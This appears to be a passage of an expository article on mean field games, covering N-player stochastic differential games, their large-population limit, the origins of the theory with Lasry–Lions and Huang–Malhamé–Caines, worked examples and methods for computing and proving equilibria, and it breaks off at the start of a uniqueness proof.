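# Mean field games: the large-population limit of N-player games, with applications to resource extraction and opinion dynamics

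## Games with many players and why they are hard to solve

Mean field game theory is the mathematical study of strategic decisions in very large populations. Each member of the population controls its own state, such as a position, a stock of oil or an opinion, and how well it does depends on the states of the others. In a large enough population, each individual has little effect on the rest and can do well by tracking only their distribution, such as how crowded each part of a square is or how much oil the other producers have left. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and independently Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, developed the theory in the mid-2000s. They started from continuous-time games with a finite number of players, N, and let N go to infinity. The infinite game is easier to solve than the finite one, mostly because the finite game becomes harder so quickly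 as players are added.

### One player

Take a single player whose state X is a number. It moves according to

dX = α dt + σ dB.

Here α is the control, the velocity the player chooses at each moment. B is Brownian motion, a continuous random jitter, and σ sets its strength. The player incurs a running cost until a final time T, for instance ½α² for effort plus f(X) for being in a bad place, and a terminal cost g(X) at T. The noise makes the total cost random, so the player minimises its expected value.

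The standard method works backward from the end. Let u(t, x) be the value function, the lowest expected cost that the player can still achieve from time t and state x. Cardaliaguet (2021), in *A short course on Mean field games*, derives the equation for u from one observation: a player who wants to act well from now on can forget how it got here. The best expected cost from here therefore equals the cost of the next short interval plus the best expected cost from wherever the state then lands, with the control chosen to make that sum as small as possible. Shrinking the interval to zero turns this into the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation, which for the costs above reads

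−∂ₜu − (σ²/2) ∂ₓₓu + ½(∂ₓu)² = f(x), with u(T, x) = g(x).

The second term is the effect of the noise, and the third results from the player choosing the best control, α = −∂ₓu. With this control, the player moves toward states with a lower future cost, and moves faster where that cost falls more steeply.

The problem has a closed-form solution when, for example, f(x) = ½x² and g = 0, so that the player wants to stay near zero. The best control is then α = −tanh(T − t)·x. Far from the end, the factor tanh(T − t) is close to 1, and the player moves back toward zero at a rate about equal to its distance from it. Near the end, the factor falls to zero, because effort still adds to the cost and little time is left to benefit from it. Noise raises the expected cost but doesn't change the rule, which is a special feature of quadratic costs.

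### Many players and what they can react to

Now let N players each have their own state, control and noise, and let player i's running cost fᵢ depend on everybody's states. Minimising the cost no longer defines a solution, because each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. The usual replacement is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. *On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria* (Lacker, 2018) also uses a weaker version, the epsilon-Nash equilibrium, in which a player who deviates alone can gain at most a small amount epsilon.

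In continuous time, this definition is incomplete until it specifies what a strategy can depend on. An open-loop strategy is a function of the random noises only, while a closed-loop strategy is a function of time and the current states of all players. For a single controller, the choice makes no difference to the best achievable cost, but in games the two kinds of equilibrium are typically distinct, as *Closed-loop convergence for mean field games with common noise* (2021) points out. If one player deviates, players using open-loop strategies do not react. Players using closed-loop strategies keep the same rules but act differently, because the deviation changes the states that those rules take as input.

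Carmona, Fouque and Sun (2013), in *Mean Field Games and Systemic Risk*, solved a game in which both equilibria have explicit formulas. The state of each of N banks is the logarithm of its reserves. Reserves drift toward the average X̄ at rate a, and each bank can add a control α by borrowing or lending. A bank pays ½α² plus (k/2)(X̄ − Xᵢ)² for straying from the average. (The original has a further parameter for the incentive to borrow, here set to zero.) In both equilibria each bank uses the control

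αᵢ = (1 − 1/N) η (X̄ − Xᵢ).

Far from the final date, η settles at the positive solution of 2aη + θη² = k, where θ is 1 − 1/N in the open-loop case and 1 − 1/N² in the closed-loop case. With a = 1 and k = 10, the strength of the pull toward the average, (1 − 1/N)η, is as follows.

| Number of banks | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.45 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 2.16 | 2.09 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 2.29 |
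| limit | 2.32 | 2.32 |

Banks make less effort in the closed-loop game than in the open-loop game. When a bank raises its reserves, it also raises the average, and the other banks respond by raising theirs toward it. Because the others will close part of the gap, each bank does a little less itself. With 100 banks, this effect almost disappears. Carmona (2020) notes in *Applications of Mean Field Games in Financial Engineering and Economic Theory* that the open-loop equilibrium has the form of a closed-loop rule, because each bank's control depends only on current states, yet it is not a closed-loop equilibrium. This could not happen in an ordinary optimisation problem.

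Closed-loop equilibria are usually the more realistic ones, since real competitors do watch and answer each other. They are also much harder to compute.

### N equations in N times d dimensions

In a closed-loop equilibrium the value function of player i depends on the states of all players, x₁ to x_N. Player i faces the HJB equation of a single controller, except that the other players' movements are now part of its surroundings. Each of them, player j, moves at the speed −∂ⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is that player's own value function. Putting this in gives, for every i,

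−∂ₜvᵢ − (σ²/2) Σⱼ ∂ⱼⱼvᵢ + ½(∂ᵢvᵢ)² + Σ_{j≠i} (∂ⱼvⱼ)(∂ⱼvᵢ) = fᵢ(x₁, …, x_N).

The last sum on the left couples the equations. v₁ depends on v₂, v₃ and the rest, and each of those depends on v₁, so all the equations must be solved together. If each player's state has d coordinates, there are N unknown functions, each depending on time and N × d state variables. Cardaliaguet, Delarue and colleagues (2015) call these equations the Nash system in *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games*.

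The obvious way to solve such equations is to tabulate the functions on a grid. With one player, d = 1, and 100 grid points per axis, this takes 100 numbers per time step. With N = 10, the grid has 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ points, and there are ten functions to tabulate. At eight bytes per number, one time step takes eight billion terabytes. A coarse grid with ten points per axis would need only 800 gigabytes, but adding an eleventh player would multiply the number of grid points by ten.

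If the players are interchangeable, the problem is smaller but still too large. The same function then works for every player, and the order of the other nine players' states doesn't matter. On the 100-point grid, this leaves about 4 × 10¹⁴ numbers to store per time step, or some 3,000 terabytes.

Methods that avoid grids have made real progress, mostly for problems with one decision-maker. Cohen, Hebner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs*, used neural networks to accurately solve single-controller HJB equations in up to 200 dimensions. For games, a common approach is fictitious play, which solves each player's problem with everyone else's strategy held fixed and repeats this until the strategies stop changing. Andersson, Andersson and Ljung (2026), in *Convergence of fictitious play for fully coupled FBSDEs*, proved that under suitable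 conditions the error shrinks geometrically from round to round, and they confirmed the rate in a bank-lending game with 2 and with 20 players. They still describe accurate and scalable computation for these games as an open problem. *Linearly Solvable Continuous-Time General-Sum Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) identifies a class of games with a special structure, in which a change of variables separates the equations and makes them linear, so that random sampling can replace the grid.

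Players also lack the information that closed-loop strategies in the full game require, a more basic problem that faster computation would not solve. Such a strategy is a rule that takes the state of every rival as input. A fishing boat or a small oil company does not have this information, though it might know roughly how its rivals' states are distributed.

### The idea from physics

Physicists met a similar problem in gases, where every molecule can affect every other. They simplified it with the mean field approximation, which replaces the many separate influences on a particle with their average. This is reasonable when the particles are interchangeable, so that only their distribution matters, and interact weakly, meaning that each contributes about 1/N of the force on any other.

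Mark Kac gave the idea a precise form in the 1950s. "Chaos" here means statistical independence. In the definition that *Random many-particle systems* (2011) attributes to Kac, the joint probability distribution of any fixed number k of particles approaches the product of k copies of the one-particle distribution as N grows. "Propagation" means that if the particles start out independent, this property still holds in the limit at later times, even though they interact. Kac proved it for a simplified gas, and Henry McKean extended the idea to particles that move by Brownian motion with a drift.

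The bank example shows this in a simple case, where the banks apply no controls, have independent noises and all start at zero. Each bank then follows dXᵢ = a(X̄ − Xᵢ)dt + σdBᵢ. Averaging these equations cancels the attraction terms, so X̄ is σ times the average of N independent Brownian motions, and its variance at time t is σ²t/N. The covariance between any two banks is even smaller. As N grows, X̄ therefore tends to zero, and in the limit the banks are independent, each drifting back toward zero. The average still acts on every bank but is no longer random. This requires independent noises, because a shock that hits all the banks together does not average out, however many there are.

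For general particle systems, Cardaliaguet proves the same result by giving each particle an imaginary twin. The twin has the same starting point and the same noise, but its drift depends on the theoretical distribution instead of the actual positions of the N particles. The gap between a particle and its twin has only two sources, the gaps already accumulated by the other particles and the sampling error from representing a distribution by N random points. Because the twins are independent of one another, the sampling error vanishes as N grows, by the law of large numbers, and over a finite time the accumulated gaps can magnify it only by a bounded factor. A standard bound on the gap, quoted by Cardaliaguet and colleagues, shrinks like N^(−1/2) when the state is one-dimensional, so a hundred times as many particles reduce it tenfold. In ten dimensions the exponent is −1/10, and the same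 increase reduces the bound by only a little more than a third.

### When the particles plan ahead

This theorem assumes a rule of motion that does not change with the number of particles. Players are interchangeable, and each has a weight of 1/N in the others' costs, but the theorem does not apply to them directly because a player's rule of motion, −∂ᵢvᵢ, comes from the Nash system and changes with N. Cardaliaguet and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle. Symmetry guarantees that vᵢ depends only on the player's own state and the distribution of the others, but it is a different function for every N, and one would first have to show that these functions converge as N grows.

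Players' reactions to one another also make these games hard to solve. A single molecule has little effect on a gas, but in a closed-loop game one player's deviation can spread through everyone else's responses. In an extreme case, all the others imitate player 1, who then moves the whole population no matter how large N is. Lacker addressed this possibility by showing that, in an averaged sense, not too many players can have this kind of influence at once.

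A particle responds to the current distribution, but a player planning up to time T needs to know how the population will be distributed at every moment until then. That future distribution depends on what all the players do, which depends on what they expect. Cardaliaguet treats it as a forecast that all players share and that proves correct in equilibrium. A mean field game therefore needs two equations, one running backward in time for the players' decisions and one running forward for the population.

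### Games with a continuum of players

Economists worked with infinite populations long before mean field games. In 1964 Robert Aumann described markets with a continuum of traders, one for each point of an interval, so that each trader has weight zero and cannot move the price at all. In 1973 David Schmeidler extended the idea to games in general and proved that equilibria exist under mild conditions.

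In a simple example, drivers choose between two roads. One always takes 30 minutes, and the other takes 10 + 40p minutes, where p is the share of drivers on it. In equilibrium p = ½, so both roads take 30 minutes and nobody has a reason to switch. More generally, in equilibrium every choice that people make must be among the best available, given the distribution of choices.

Players in a large finite game can also gain little by deviating from the infinite game's solution. Suppose that N drivers each toss a fair coin to pick a road. A driver who takes the second road adds to its traffic, so always taking the first road saves an average of 10/N minutes compared with tossing the coin, or 0.6 seconds with a thousand drivers. Cardaliaguet proves the general statement for one-shot games with sufficiently smooth costs: for any epsilon, the infinite-population solution is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium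 once N is large enough. Conversely, equilibria of the finite games converge to a solution of the infinite game along a suitable sequence of growing N.

Many economists begin with a continuum of players. Carmona remarks that this tends to "raise eyebrows" among mathematicians, who would rather start with N players and take the limit. The results above justify the economists' approach for one-shot games like the drivers', in which each driver chooses once and has to predict only a single number, p. The drivers have no state that carries over from one day to the next and no random shocks to adjust to. An oil producer has both, and has to predict how the reserves of all its competitors will run down over decades. Economics had some models of this kind, in which a continuum of households saves against uncertain income, and Cardaliaguet and colleagues regard the mean field equations as the continuous-time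 counterpart of these models. But the models described market equilibria without deriving them from games with finitely many players.

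## How the theory began: Lasry and Lions, and Huang, Malhamé and Caines

Two groups, working separately between 2003 and 2007, supplied that derivation for games that unfold over time and reached essentially the same pair of equations. Lasry and Lions, mathematicians in Paris, were interested in applications to economics and finance. Huang, Caines and Malhamé, control engineers who began the work in Montreal, wanted to regulate the transmitting power of mobile phones.

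### Players who care about long-run averages

The seven-page note *Jeux à champ moyen. I* (Lasry and Lions, 2006) considered players who play forever and minimize their average cost per unit of time. Player i moves according to dXᵢ = αᵢdt + σdBᵢ, with independent noises. The space is a circle, or a torus in d dimensions, so the players stay in a bounded region. In the simplest version, a player's cost per unit of time is ½αᵢ² for effort plus F(x, m) for being at x, where m is the empirical distribution of the other players.

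With a long-run average, the starting point does not matter and there is no final date, so both the best control and the distribution of each player's position settle into a form that does not change over time.

The players also know very little. Each one's control depends only on its own state, because it can't see the others. Suppose that everyone except player i has chosen such a rule. Their states then move independently of one another and of player i, and each has a stationary probability density mⱼ. At any position x, player i therefore faces an expected cost Vᵢ(x), the average of F over independent draws of the other N − 1 positions. This is a fixed function of x, so player i is back to the problem of a single controller:

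−(σ²/2) vᵢ″ + ½(vᵢ′)² + λᵢ = Vᵢ(x),

−(σ²/2) mᵢ″ − (vᵢ′mᵢ)′ = 0.

The first line is the HJB equation. Here λᵢ is the lowest average cost that player i can achieve, and vᵢ measures how much worse it is to start from one position than from another. The best control is −vᵢ′. The second line is the Kolmogorov equation for the density that results when player i uses this control.

For N players this gives N pairs of equations, each in d variables, instead of the Nash system's N equations in N × d variables. For ten players on a circle with 100 grid points, this means computing 2,000 numbers, compared with 10²¹ per time step for the Nash system. Alain Bensoussan and Jens Frehse had studied the larger systems for long-run average games since the 1980s. Each HJB equation in those systems contains the other players' controls, whereas in Lasry and Lions's version the HJB equations affect one another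 only through the densities. Bardi and Feleqi (2015) compare the two approaches in *Nonlinear Elliptic Systems and Mean Field Games*.

### Taking the limit

As N grows, the N pairs of equations reduce to one:

−(σ²/2) v″ + ½(v′)² + λ = F(x, m),

−(σ²/2) m″ − (v′m)′ = 0.

Lasry and Lions only hinted at the proof in print. Ermal Feleqi later wrote it out in full, for more general costs and several interacting populations, using estimates from joint work with Martino Bardi. The argument assumes that F changes smoothly with the distribution, and it has three parts.

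The proof begins with bounds that do not depend on N. The left-hand side of each HJB equation has the same form for every N. Only Vᵢ changes with N, and its size and slope stay within fixed limits. This keeps λᵢ, vᵢ and mᵢ within fixed limits too, so they converge along some sequence of growing N. The difficult step is bounding the slope of vᵢ. Bardi and Feleqi did this for a wide range of effort costs, including those of players with a maximum speed, for whom the term ½(vᵢ′)² takes a different form. Comparable bounds are much harder to find for the Nash system, where each equation gains new terms with every added player.

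Next, the players become alike, because any two of them have N − 2 rivals in common and so face crowds that differ by an amount of order 1/N. Their expected costs are then nearly equal, and so are their controls and densities. Even in equilibria where identical players behave differently, those differences must therefore vanish as N grows.

The other players' positions are now independent draws from almost the same density m, so by the law of large numbers their empirical distribution approaches m, and Vᵢ(x) approaches F(x, m). Any limit of the N-player equilibria therefore solves the limit equations. If these equations have only one solution, all the equilibria converge to it. Lasry and Lions proved uniqueness under what is now called the monotonicity condition, roughly that players prefer to be where others are not. They also worked out what happens to the equations as the noise disappears.

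One example has an explicit solution. The players are on a line, and a player at x has a cost of ½x² minus c/2 times its average squared distance from the others, with c between 0 and 1. Players therefore want to be near zero but away from each other. The line is infinite, but the ½x² term keeps them from drifting away. The solution is v = ½√(1 − c)·x², and m is a normal distribution with variance σ²/(2√(1 − c)). Raising c from 0 to ¾ halves the speed at which each player returns toward zero and doubles the variance from σ²/2 to σ².

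This solution is also exact for every finite N. The expected value of an average of pairwise costs does not depend on the number of opponents, so these games do not need the law of large numbers. The law matters when the cost depends on the crowd in a more complicated way, for instance through the square of a local density.

The exactness depends on the players not seeing each other. A player who could see the others would move away from them, though in this example the gain is only of order 1/N. Memory makes a bigger difference, because in long-run average games, players who can watch and remember each other's positions can punish a deviation forever. In one known example with a single mean field equilibrium, such players can sustain a wide range of other average costs, however many players there are. The 2006 theorem therefore applies to a particular kind of finite game, in which players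 have very limited information.

With quadratic effort costs, the two limit equations also collapse into one. Setting φ = √m gives

−(σ⁴/2) φ″ + F(x, φ²) φ = λφ.

This equation has the form of Schrödinger's equation for a particle in its lowest energy state, except that the potential F depends on φ. Physicists have used equations of this type since the 1920s to describe electrons that each move in the average field of the others.

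### A final date, and two models of markets

Lasry and Lions' second note, *Jeux à champ moyen. II* (2006), brought back the final date T, and with it the pair of equations, one running backward in time and the other forward. They gave general conditions under which a solution exists and is unique. Deriving these equations from finite games whose players watch each other took about another decade.

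They also showed that the equations can describe an optimal control problem in which a single planner steers the whole population. This holds when the individual cost F is the derivative, with respect to the distribution, of an overall quantity that the planner minimises together with the total effort.

That quantity usually differs from the players' total cost. In the previous section's example, the two roads have travel times of 30 and 10 + 40p minutes, and the equilibrium is p = ½. A planner who minimises 30(1 − p) + 10p + 20p² also chooses p = ½, because its derivative is the difference between the two travel times. But the average travel time is 30(1 − p) + 10p + 40p², which is lowest at p = ¼, where it equals 27.5 minutes instead of 30. Treating the game as a control problem makes equilibria easier to find and compute, but they can still be inefficient.

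Lions lectured on this work in Kyoto in November 2006, and he and Lasry published a survey based on the lectures in the Japanese Journal of Mathematics in 2007. Only the first of its three examples is the class of games from the notes. Another concerns volatility, the size of random movements in a share price. Traders who hedge options base their trades on an assumed volatility, but their trades move the price and so change the volatility. In the model, the assumed volatility has to match the volatility that results from the trades. The remaining example models how a price forms between a population of buyers and a population of sellers, each spread out over the prices at which they would trade. The two populations meet at the current price. After a deal, the buyer becomes a seller who asks for a little more, and the seller becomes a buyer who offers a little less. Lasry and Lions thus used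 "mean field" for a broader way of modelling markets, of which the games were one part.

### From mobile phones to Nash certainty equivalence

Phones in a cell can share one frequency band, so each phone's signal interferes with all the others. If one phone raises its power, the others must raise theirs to compensate. In *Individual and Mass Behaviour in Large Population Stochastic Wireless Power Control Problems*, Huang, Caines and Malhamé (2003) modelled phones that adjust their power while the quality of their connections fluctuates at random. The best rule for the whole system required each phone to have information about every other phone's signal loss, which is unrealistic. But the total interference comes from many small, independent contributions, so it should be nearly predictable. They proposed setting each phone's power as if this total were a known function of time.

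To test the idea, they first solved a simpler game with linear motion and quadratic costs. In one of their numerical cases, a player's state z follows dz = (z + u)dt + 0.3dB, where u is the player's control. The player's running cost is (z − z*)² + 0.1u², discounted at a rate of 0.5, where z* is a moving target. The target is 0.6 times the sum of the average state and 0.25, so it depends on what all the players do. Suppose that all players expect the target to stay at 0.35. The best response is then u = 1 − 4z. Under this rule the average state settles at ⅓, so the target is 0.6 × (⅓ + 0.25) = 0.35, as the players expected.

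Players who started with a wrong expectation would approach the correct one if they kept revising it. If they all expect a constant target of 0, their responses produce a long-run target of 0.15. Expecting 0.15 produces 0.236, and expecting 0.236 produces 0.285. Each round removes three sevenths of the remaining error. When every player in a large finite population uses the final rule, no one can gain much by deviating. Huang and colleagues proved this for the linear game, and also for the phones if the corresponding equations have a solution.

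Huang, Malhamé and Caines called their method Nash certainty equivalence. In control theory, "certainty equivalence" means acting on an estimate as if it were certainly true. Here the players treat the future course of the crowd as certain, and in equilibrium the crowd follows that course. In the conference paper *Nash Certainty Equivalence in Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, the three researchers drew a parallel with interacting particles, where one can also study a single typical particle in place of the whole system.

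*Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games* by Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006) gave the general version, for nonlinear motion and several classes of players. It first solves an HJB equation to find the best control for an anticipated path of the population distribution. It then solves a McKean–Vlasov equation to find the path that this control produces. A solution is a path for which the anticipated and resulting distributions are the same.

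Huang and colleagues proved that exactly one solution exists if c₁c₂ < 1, where c₁ bounds how strongly the control reacts to a change in the expected distribution, and c₂ bounds how strongly the distribution reacts to a change in the control. They could verify the bound c₁ only in a simplified linear-quadratic case, where it is small if the players affect each other weakly. They also showed that what a player can gain by deviating in the finite game approaches zero as the population grows.

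A year later, Huang, Caines and Malhamé (2007), in *Large-Population Cost-Coupled LQG Problems With Nonuniform Agents*, allowed every player to have different dynamics, provided that the mix of types is known. Their economic example is an industry where the price falls as average output rises. Each firm wants its output to be roughly proportional to the price, but changing output requires spending on hiring, layoffs or new production lines. To motivate the method, they assumed that each firm optimises and expects the others to do so too. A firm could then work out the future course of the industry by itself, through imagined rounds of response like those above. The theorems don't depend on this assumption. They show only that if everyone follows the computed rule, no player can gain much by being the only one to switch.

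### From the finite game to the limit, and back

Lasry and Lions started with equilibria of finite games and showed what they converge to as N grows. Their theorem covers every equilibrium of the stated kind, so it is useful for predicting what a large population will do. Huang, Malhamé and Caines started with the limit and used it to build strategies for the finite game. Their result suits an engineer who can program the phones, but it leaves open whether the same finite game has other, quite different equilibria.

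The contrast applies to these early theorems more than to the two programmes as a whole. Carmona and Delarue (2012), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Mean-Field Games*, date both programmes to "essentially the same time" and describe Lasry and Lions's theory, too, as a method for producing approximate equilibria. They then prove that the method works for a large class of games.

The uniqueness conditions differ more deeply, because c₁c₂ < 1 limits how strongly players influence each other, whatever the direction of the influence, while monotonicity restricts the direction and allows strong interaction as long as players avoid crowds. In the example on the line, monotonicity still holds even as c approaches 1 and the pull toward zero becomes arbitrarily weak. When players like to imitate each other, monotonicity typically fails, but c₁c₂ < 1 may still hold if the urge to imitate is weak.

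The engineers Huang, Caines and Malhamé soon adopted Lasry and Lions's term "mean field". They put it in the title of a later paper, *A Locality Generalization of the NCE (Mean Field) Principle*, in which they noted close connections with Lasry and Lions's models.

### What economists already had

Economists had studied dynamic games with a continuum of players twenty years earlier. In *Anonymous Sequential Games*, Jovanovic and Rosenthal (1986) considered players who act over a sequence of periods. Each player's payoff and probabilities of moving between states depend on its own state and action and on the distribution of everyone else's. They proved that an equilibrium exists when this distribution evolves without randomness. Bergin and Bernhardt (1989), in *Anonymous Sequential Games with Aggregate Uncertainty*, extended the result to distributions that evolve randomly, as when a recession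 hits all firms at once. In 1992 Hugo Hopenhayn applied related ideas to industries in which firms enter, grow and close while the distribution of firms stays constant, much as in Lasry and Lions's first note.

The idea of optimising against a predicted distribution wasn't new in 2006, though neither of Lasry and Lions's two notes cites Jovanovic and Rosenthal. Jovanovic and Rosenthal's games were more general in one respect, because payoffs could depend on other players' actions. Huang and colleagues excluded this, and the 2006 notes also used other players' states rather than their actions. The main advances were the link to finite games, in both directions, and the move to continuous time, where an equilibrium becomes a pair of differential equations that mathematicians already knew how to analyse and solve numerically.

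Lasry and Lions explained their motives in 2011 lecture notes with Olivier Guéant, which describe three routes to the theory, from physics, game theory and economics. The economic route starts from standard market theory, where people need to know only their own situation and the prices, while in a game with few players they must think about each rival. Mean field games cover situations in between, where people care about how others are doing as a group, for instance because they care about their own rank in the distribution of wealth.

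Much of the theory after 2007 first became public in the courses that Lions gave at the Collège de France in Paris until 2012. In these courses he introduced the master equation, a single equation for a player's value as a function of time, the player's own state and the distribution of the whole population. For several years, many researchers learned the subject from videos of the lectures and from Pierre Cardaliaguet's notes.

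## The standard model: rewards that depend on the population

Most later work on mean field games builds on the model in Lasry and Lions's second note, in which the game ends at a fixed time T. Each player's reward depends on its own state, its control and the distribution of the whole population. The theory is usually written in terms of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The players differ only in their starting states and the noise that affects them, so one typical player can represent them all.

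### A typical player's problem

The typical player's state X moves according to dX = α dt + σ dB, as for a single controller. Let m(t) be the distribution of the population at time t. The player minimises

E[ ∫₀ᵀ (L(X, α) + F(X, m(t))) dt + G(X(T), m(T)) ].

L is the cost of effort, often ½α². F is the running cost of being at x when the population has distribution m(t), and G is the corresponding cost at the final time. For people who dislike crowding, F(x, m) could be the share of the population within a metre of x.

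The player takes the whole path of m, from time 0 to T, as given, because a single player in an infinite population has no effect on it. F(x, m(t)) is then an ordinary function of time and place, and the player faces a single-agent control problem.

### One equation backward in time and one forward

Let u(t, x) again be the value function. Over a short interval of length h, a player at x pays about (L(x, α) + F(x, m(t)))h. It moves by αh plus a random amount with mean zero and variance σ²h. The expected value of u at its new position is therefore about

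u + h(∂ₜu + α ∂ₓu + (σ²/2) ∂ₓₓu).

The noise enters through the second derivative because shocks to the left and right cancel to first order. Where u curves upward, though, a random move in either direction raises the expected cost. The value u(t, x) has to equal the lowest possible sum of the cost over the interval and this expected value. Subtracting u from both sides and dividing by h gives the HJB equation:

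−∂ₜu − (σ²/2) ∂ₓₓu + H(x, ∂ₓu) = F(x, m(t)), with u(T, x) = G(x, m(T)).

The term −∂ₜu is the rate at which the remaining cost falls as time passes at a fixed position. H, the Hamiltonian, collects everything that depends on the control:

H(x, p) = the maximum over α of −αp − L(x, α).

Here p is ∂ₓu, the extra future cost per unit of distance to the right. Moving at velocity α saves future costs at the rate −αp and requires effort at the rate L, so H is the largest net rate of saving. For L = ½α², the best control is −p and H = ½p². In general, the best control is −∂H/∂p, because small adjustments to α near its best value have no first-order effect on the net saving, so H changes with p at the rate −α.

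Now suppose that everyone uses this best control, written α*(t, x), and that their starting points and noises are independent. By the law of large numbers, the share of the population in any region then equals the probability that the typical player is there. Cardaliaguet finds how this distribution moves by following the average of an arbitrary smooth function φ of the state, which changes at the rate

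E[α* φ′ + (σ²/2) φ″].

Writing the averages as integrals over the density m and integrating by parts gives the Kolmogorov equation:

∂ₜm − (σ²/2) ∂ₓₓm + ∂ₓ(α* m) = 0, with m(0) = m₀.

The product α*m is the flow of players past each point. The density falls where more players leave than arrive. The second-derivative term describes how the noise scatters players, which flattens peaks in the density.

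These two equations form the mean field system. Finding the best control from the HJB equation requires m, and finding m from the Kolmogorov equation requires that control. The initial distribution fixes m at time 0, but the final cost fixes u at time T and depends on the unknown m(T). One therefore can't start at either end and compute both functions step by step.

Huang, Malhamé and Caines avoid this problem by starting with a forecast m of the whole path. Let Φ(m) be the path that results when everyone responds optimally to the forecast. A mean field equilibrium is a fixed point of Φ, a path with Φ(m) = m. Delarue (2022) uses the same definition in *Mean-Field Games* but warns that it does not prove that finite games converge to such a path.

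### An example with an explicit solution

Suppose hikers are spread along a trail and want to end the day near the rest of the group. The only running cost is ½α² for effort. The terminal cost at time T for a hiker at x is (q/2)(x − M)², where M is the population's mean position at T and q is positive.

If everyone expects the final mean to be c, the value function has the form u = ½k(t)(x − c)² + r(t). Substituting this into the HJB equation and matching the terms in (x − c)² gives k′ = k² with k(T) = q. The solution is

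k(t) = q / (1 + q(T − t)),

and the best control is −k(t)(x − c). The other function, r, is the expected cost of the noise and does not affect the control. Under this control, the mean position moves toward c, and by time T its distance from c has shrunk by the factor 1/(1 + qT). The mean therefore ends at c only if it started there. The game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the mean stays put and each hiker's control is −q/(1 + q(T − t)) times the distance from it.

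With q = T = 1 and no noise, each hiker's distance from the mean halves. A hiker who starts 2 kilometres away walks at a constant speed and ends 1 kilometre away, at a total cost of 1: ½ for the effort and ½ for the remaining distance. Staying put or walking all the way to the mean would cost 2. With noise, a population with initial variance V ends with variance V/4 + σ²/2.

### Computing an equilibrium

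Most games have no explicit solution, but the definition of equilibrium suggests a procedure:

1. Guess a path m.
2. Solve the HJB equation backward from T.
3. Solve the Kolmogorov equation forward from 0.
4. Replace the guess with a weighted average of the old guess and the new path.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the path stops changing.

Both equations involve only one player's state, so the computation needed to solve them does not grow with the number of players. When the penalty for effort α is ½α², the HJB equation is especially easy to solve backward in time, because substituting w = exp(−u/σ²) makes it linear: ∂ₜw + (σ²/2) ∂ₓₓw = Fw/σ².

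The averaging in step 4 can decide whether the procedure works. Without it, each round in the hikers' game multiplies the error in the expected mean by qT/(1 + qT). With q = T = 1 the error halves every time. Now let q = −¾, so that the hikers want to end far from the mean. The factor becomes −3. If the true mean is 0 and everyone expects it to be 1, they all head left and the mean ends at −3. If they expect −3, it ends at 9, and after that at −27. Yet this game also has only one equilibrium, with the mean at 0. Giving the new path a weight of one fifth instead produces the guesses 1, 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008. (If qT is −1 or less, the reward for distance outweighs the effort and there is no best control.)

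In general, we don't know in advance how small the weight must be. Fictitious play gives equal weight to all past rounds, so the weight of the newest one falls steadily. Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo (2015) introduced it for mean field games in *Learning in Mean Field Games* and proved that it converges in potential games, where F and G are derivatives of overall quantities with respect to the distribution, as in Lasry and Lions's link to optimal control. *Generalized conditional gradient and learning in potential mean field games* (2021) explains why this class is favourable by showing that fictitious play is then a standard optimisation method. Each best response minimises a simplified version of the overall quantity, and the averaging takes a step toward that minimum.

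Meynard (2026), in *Learning controls in mean field games*, studied a version in which players average the controls they have observed instead of the distributions. This version converges in potential games whose costs are convex in a player's own state and control, even if random shocks affect all players at once. Meynard could not remove the convexity assumption in general and left open whether this kind of learning needs it.

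Researchers have also proved convergence for some games in which players avoid crowds, but it is not guaranteed in general. So it is useful to check the exploitability of the current guess, which is the most one player could gain by deviating while everyone else follows it. Exploitability is zero at an equilibrium.

### Why an equilibrium exists

The procedure can fail even when an equilibrium exists, so existence proofs use fixed-point theorems instead. Brouwer's theorem says that any continuous map from a closed disc to itself sends at least one point to itself. Schauder's theorem extends this to infinite-dimensional sets, such as sets of paths of distributions. The set must be closed and convex, and the map's values must lie in a compact set, roughly one that finitely many balls can cover, however small their radius.

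Cardaliaguet applies the theorem to games with quadratic effort costs. He assumes that F and G are bounded and change at a limited rate as the position or the distribution changes. He measures the distance between two distributions as the smallest average distance that players must travel to turn one into the other.

Under these assumptions, a small change in starting position changes the best achievable cost only slightly. The slope of u and the speed at which players choose to move therefore have fixed bounds, whatever the forecast. As a result, the population cannot spread out without limit, and between times s and t its distribution can move by at most a constant times √|t − s|. The paths that respect these limits form a compact, convex set, which Φ maps into itself. Φ is also continuous, because a small change in the forecast leads to small changes in the value function, the control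 and the resulting path. By Schauder's theorem, there is then a path with Φ(m) = m.

The hikers' final cost is unbounded, so this proof does not cover their game. Delarue treats such linear-quadratic games separately. Their value function is quadratic and can be found almost explicitly.

Schauder's theorem does not show how to find the equilibrium or whether it is the only one. If the horizon T is short enough, a simpler argument shows how to find it and that it is unique. Players have little time to respond, so a change in the forecast produces a smaller change in the outcome. Repeating the procedure therefore shrinks every error, even without averaging. In the game with q = −¾, this happens when T is less than ⅔. Cardaliaguet and colleagues point out that uniqueness can fail over longer periods, so guaranteeing it requires another condition.

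### Dislike of crowds and uniqueness

Lasry and Lions's monotonicity condition requires, for any two distributions m and m′, that

∫ (F(x, m) − F(x, m′)) d(m − m′)(x) ≥ 0,

and the same for G. The integral compares two changes, in the number of players at each place and in the cost of being there. It is positive if places tend to become more costly when they become more crowded.

For example, suppose people choose between two rooms, and the cost of being in a room is the share of people in it. Moving from an even split to 70% and 30% changes the shares by 0.2 and −0.2, and the costs by the same amounts. Multiplying each room's change in share by its change in cost and adding the results gives 0.08, so the condition holds. If people like company and the cost is minus the share, the sum is −0.08 and the condition fails.

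The condition also holds in cases other than simple crowding. It holds if F does not depend on the population, since the integral is then zero. It also holds if F(x, m) is the average of exp(−(x − y)²) over the positions y of the other players, so that nearby players matter most. *On monotonicity conditions for Mean Field Games* (Graber and Mészáros, 2022) gives another family, in which F(x, m) is f(x) times the population average of f, for any function f. The integral is then the square of the difference between the averages of f over the two populations.

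To prove uniqueness, suppose that a game with effort cost ½α² has two equilibria, (u₁, m₁) and (u₂, m₂), and consider

I(t) = ∫ (u₁ − u₂)(m₁ − m₂) dx.

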